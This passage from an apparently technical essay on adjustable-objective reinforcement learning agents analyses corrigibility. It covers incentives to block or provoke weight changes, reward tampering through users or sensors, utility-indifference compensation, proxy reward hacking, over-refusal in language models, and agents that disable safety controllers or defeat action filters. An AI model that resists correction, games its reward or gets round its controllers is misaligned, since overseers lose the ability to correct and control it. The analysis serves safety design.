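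The guarantee for the agent that ignores changes holds only if the reward function has no direct effect on the environment and each reward depends only on the state. A warehouse robot could break the first condition if it displayed its weights and other robots kept clear of it whenever speed had a high weight. Changing the display would then help the robot even under its present objective.

An agent can tamper with its objective in ways other than overwriting the weights. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) also lists influencing the users who train a reward model and manipulating the reward function's inputs. An adjustable agent could do the equivalent by getting the operator to choose convenient weights or by fooling the sensors that measure the features. For instance, if the apologising agent maximized a reward based on its user's reactions, it would have a reason to keep the user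 looking pleased.

### What training teaches about changes

Keeping the weights fixed within each training episode, as AMOR did, tends to produce an agent that acts as if its weights were permanent. No episode contains a change, so the agent cannot learn that changes happen or that blocking them increases its reward. Value-based methods can have the same effect even if the weights change during episodes. The envelope update uses the same w to score the current step and all later ones, so the corridor robot would still learn a value of 1.729 for going left.

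*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) proves similar results for a related case, in which a supervisor sometimes overrides the agent's actions. At convergence, Q-learning behaves as if nobody ever intervened, because its target uses the best next action whether or not the supervisor would allow it. Sarsa, a related algorithm, instead uses either the next action the agent's own policy would choose or the one that actually happened. In the first version, the agent again ignores the supervisor. In the second, it takes interventions into account and may learn to avoid states where they occur. Methods that simply search for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, can favour any form of evasion that works.

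The theorems concern overridden actions, not changed weights, and describe what algorithms learn in the limit, so they are not a guarantee for an adjustable robot. A neural network may behave differently in situations it has never encountered. An agent that ignores changes also has no reason to protect the overseer's ability to make them. If blocking took no time, the corridor robot would value both plans at 1.729 and might block by chance. If the shortest route to A ran over the receiver's cable, the robot would take that route and damage the cable.

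Developers can also accidentally restore the incentive to avoid corrections. Suppose they train several versions of a robot, test them with an overseer who changes the objective's weights, and keep the version that scores highest on the original objective. Because this selects for the highest total reward, it favours a version that happens to avoid corrections. A language model might try to avoid them even without such training, since it could read about a planned change in its prompt and reason about the consequences.

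Changing the weights at random during training prepares an agent for mid-task changes, but it can also teach the agent to anticipate them, because PPO learns from the rewards that actually follow an action. If a simulated overseer always changes the weights after the robot collects A, the robot can learn that going left earns 1 and blocking earns 1.556. A designer can avoid this by timing the changes independently of the robot's behaviour. Another option is to replace the rewards after the change with the value that the critic predicts under the old weights.

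An overseer can test for foresight by running the agent from the same state with and without signs of an upcoming change. With weights (1, 1), the corridor robot should go left in both cases. If it stands still or goes right only when there are signs of a change, it is probably taking the change into account.

### Compensating the agent

Utility indifference, an idea that Armstrong introduced in 2010, removes the incentive even from an agent that foresees the change. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give the agent a one-off corrective reward when its objective changes:

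C = V*_old − V_new

V*_old is the most the agent could still have expected to earn under the old reward, and V_new is what it now expects to earn under the new one. Just after the corridor robot collects A, B is worth 0.81 under the old weights and the best plan under the new weights is worth 0, so the corrective reward is 0.81. Discounted to the start, this adds 0.729 to the 1 from collecting A, so going left is again worth 1.729, compared with 1.556 for blocking.

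The correction also removes any reason for the robot to seek a change. If the overseer instead raised B's worth to 3, the robot could expect 2.43 from then on, so C would be 0.81 − 2.43 = −1.62 and the total from the start would still be 1.729. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that, when the change happens at a set time, such an agent acts optimally for the old reward before the change and for the new reward after it.

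In the main example, an agent influences the conditions for a later reward. A robot is supposed to give wristbands to concert-goers who appear to be adults, and it later earns rewards for serving drinks to people with wristbands. If it maximizes the sum of the two rewards, it gives everyone a wristband, for an expected return of 0.99 per person, compared with 0.50 if it gives them only to people who look old enough. A corrective reward given between the two jobs cancels the gain from the extra wristbands, so the robot again gives them out based on how old people look.

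A preference-conditioned critic can estimate both terms of the correction, because it predicts values under both the old and new weights. But errors in these estimates create new incentives. If the critic estimated the old value at less than about 0.62 instead of 0.81, the robot would again gain by blocking a change, and if it overestimated that value, the robot would gain by provoking changes. Armstrong and O'Rourke also point out that the agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting the correction, so it has no reason to keep it.

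When the designer calculates the compensation also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version for shutdown, in which the compensation equals the reward the system would expect once it reaches the state where someone can press the button. The system may still take a route that avoids that state. In one example it accepts shutdown, but only because avoiding the button would slightly reduce its reward.

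An indifferent agent also won't help its overseer find mistakes. Everitt and colleagues describe agents that would help, because they treat what the user tells them as evidence about an objective they don't yet know. In the rocks-and-diamonds example, such an agent would go to the user to find out what to collect. However, it might pressure people for information or disregard a correction that it wrongly considers uninformative. An adjustable policy instead follows its weights whether or not they reflect what the overseer wants.

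### Harms that no feature measures

An overseer can't put a weight on something the agent doesn't measure. Suppose a vase stands in cell 1 of the corridor, and the robot breaks it on the way to B. If no feature counts broken vases, the overseer can keep the robot out of cell 1 only by making B worthless or harmful, which means giving up B. The feature totals don't show the damage either, so someone has to notice it by other means.

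In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) tested agents whose training reward left out part of the true reward. In a pandemic simulation, the training reward gave a weight of 10 to controlling infections, 0.1 to keeping restrictions low and 0.01 to avoiding abrupt changes. The true reward also included a political term with a weight of 10, the same as controlling infections.

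Researchers trained policies to do well under the worst reward consistent with a known correlation to the training reward. One version allowed any such reward, while the other allowed only weighted sums of the known features. When the evaluation also included features missing from training, the first version's worst-case performance hardly changed and the second's declined. A designer who assumes the feature list is complete can therefore lose robustness to missing features.

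### Proxies under extreme weights

Features on the list may still be imperfect measures of what people care about. Suppose a cleaning robot has one feature for the reduction in visible dirt and another that penalizes moving furniture. It can sweep, which scores (8, 0), or pull a rug over the dirt, which scores (10, −4). With weights of 0.5 each, sweeping scores 4 and the rug 3. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, sweeping scores 7.2 and the rug 8.6. When the weight on visible dirt exceeds two-thirds, the robot hides the dirt, because the penalty for moving furniture no longer offsets the extra points the first feature gives for hiding it.

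Liu and colleagues' theory helps to explain why such flaws get worse under pressure. They compare a new policy with a reference policy whose behaviour is already known. The proxy, which is the reward used in training, has a correlation r with the true reward in the situations the reference policy encounters. In situations that it never encounters, the two rewards can differ by any amount. With both rewards scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, the improvement in average true reward is at least

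r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

Here P is the new policy's average proxy reward, and χ² measures how much the new policy's distribution of states and actions differs from the reference policy's. The bound applies only if the reference policy has some chance of doing anything the new policy might do.

If r = 0.8, a modest change in behaviour with P = 1 and χ² = 2 guarantees an improvement in true reward of at least 0.8 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. If the agent raises P to 2 by behaving very differently, with χ² = 20, the bound is 1.6 − 0.6 × 4 = −0.8, so the true reward may fall below that of the reference policy even though P has doubled.

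This analysis concerns a single proxy reward, but it suggests that when an operator puts nearly all the weight on one feature, the agent has more reason to leave familiar behaviour in search of a higher score on that feature and less reason to avoid doing badly on the others. The language models that refused harmless questions about yogurt when harmlessness had a high weight may be an example.

The method also calculates which feature weights would be worst for a trained policy, so an inspector can see which flaws in the reward would do the most damage. However, it requires an estimate of r, whose value designers rarely know. It trains a policy for one given proxy, so a designer would have to adapt the method to work with adjustable weights.

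### Constraints outside the weights

Some requirements should hold whatever the operator asks for. Fixed terms in the training objective, like BFM-Zero's safety penalties, can help enforce them, but the agent may still violate a requirement if it gains enough elsewhere. A stricter method, called runtime assurance, checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any that is unsafe. The backup controller that does the checking works without access to the policy or its weights, so changing the weights can't switch it off.

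In *Stacked Universal Successor Feature Approximators for Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Cannon, Gresavage and colleagues (2024) combined successor features with a backup controller. In their main simulation, a small spacecraft inspected 100 points on a satellite while trying to save fuel. When an action would have caused a crash or broken a speed limit, the backup controller changed it as little as possible. The successor-feature agent had a separate network for each feature, an arrangement they call stacking. They compared this agent with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control.

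The table shows fuel use during training, scaled so that the highest value is 1. The agents trained with the controller also received a small penalty at every step where the controller intervened.

| Agent | Without the backup controller | With the backup controller |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, fixed weights | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Standard, adjustable weights | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Successor features, fixed weights | 0.00 | 0.03 |
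| Successor features, adjustable weights | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Without the controller, all four agents used little fuel. With it, the standard agents used far more, while the successor-feature agents used only slightly more. Cannon and colleagues suggest that separate networks are better at learning how the controller behaves. But the successor-feature agent with the controller had about 26 times as many parameters as the standard one, and fuel use varied widely. A version that shared one network among the features had about a fifth as many parameters as the stacked version and used more fuel, so network size may explain part of the difference. The experiment tested efficiency more than safety, but it shows that adding a constraint to a finished agent can change its performance a great deal, so designers should train and test the two together.

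The penalty for triggering the controller has a weight, like the other reward terms. If an operator set that weight to zero, the controller would still block unsafe actions, but the agent would have no direct reason to avoid triggering it. The penalty also gives the agent a reason to prevent interventions by any available means, including by disabling the controller. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned action filter. Leaving out the penalty and training the agent to ignore interventions would weaken the incentive to prevent them, but the agent would then rely on the controller and could be dangerous without it.

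A backup controller also can't prevent harms that nobody has measured. It can keep the corridor robot from breaking the vase only if it can detect the vase or its designer has marked cell 1 as off limits.

### Who can set the weights

A designer can also restrict the range of allowed weights outside the policy. The designer could instead train only on acceptable weights, but this may make the agent perform worse. When Cannon and colleagues narrowed the training range from 0–1 to 0.4–0.6, their successor-feature agent used more fuel, although the standard agent used less. It may be better to train on a wide range and let operators use only part of it.

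The trained network then also contains the behaviour for the forbidden weights. Making an ordinary policy do harm requires retraining it, but someone who gains access to an adjustable policy's preference input may only have to change a few numbers, such as the weight on harmlessness in a combination of language models. That input therefore needs at least as much protection as the controls of a dangerous machine. A separate program can check who is changing the weights, reject values outside the allowed range and keep a log that neither the operator nor the agent can edit.

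These checks are harder with some methods. If the weights are part of a language model's prompt, as in MAESTRO, anyone who can add text to the prompt may be able to change them. The numbers in an FB task vector have no individual meaning, so a program can't reject a harmful vector just by checking that each number is within a range. It would have to check the reward that produced the vector, or simulate the resulting behaviour first.

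Anyone who obtains a copy of the network can bypass all of these checks. A developer could instead train a second network to imitate the adjustable policy only at the allowed preference weights, and release that one. The imitation data would contain no examples of the forbidden behaviour, but the developer would still have to test what the second network does when someone enters weights outside the allowed range.
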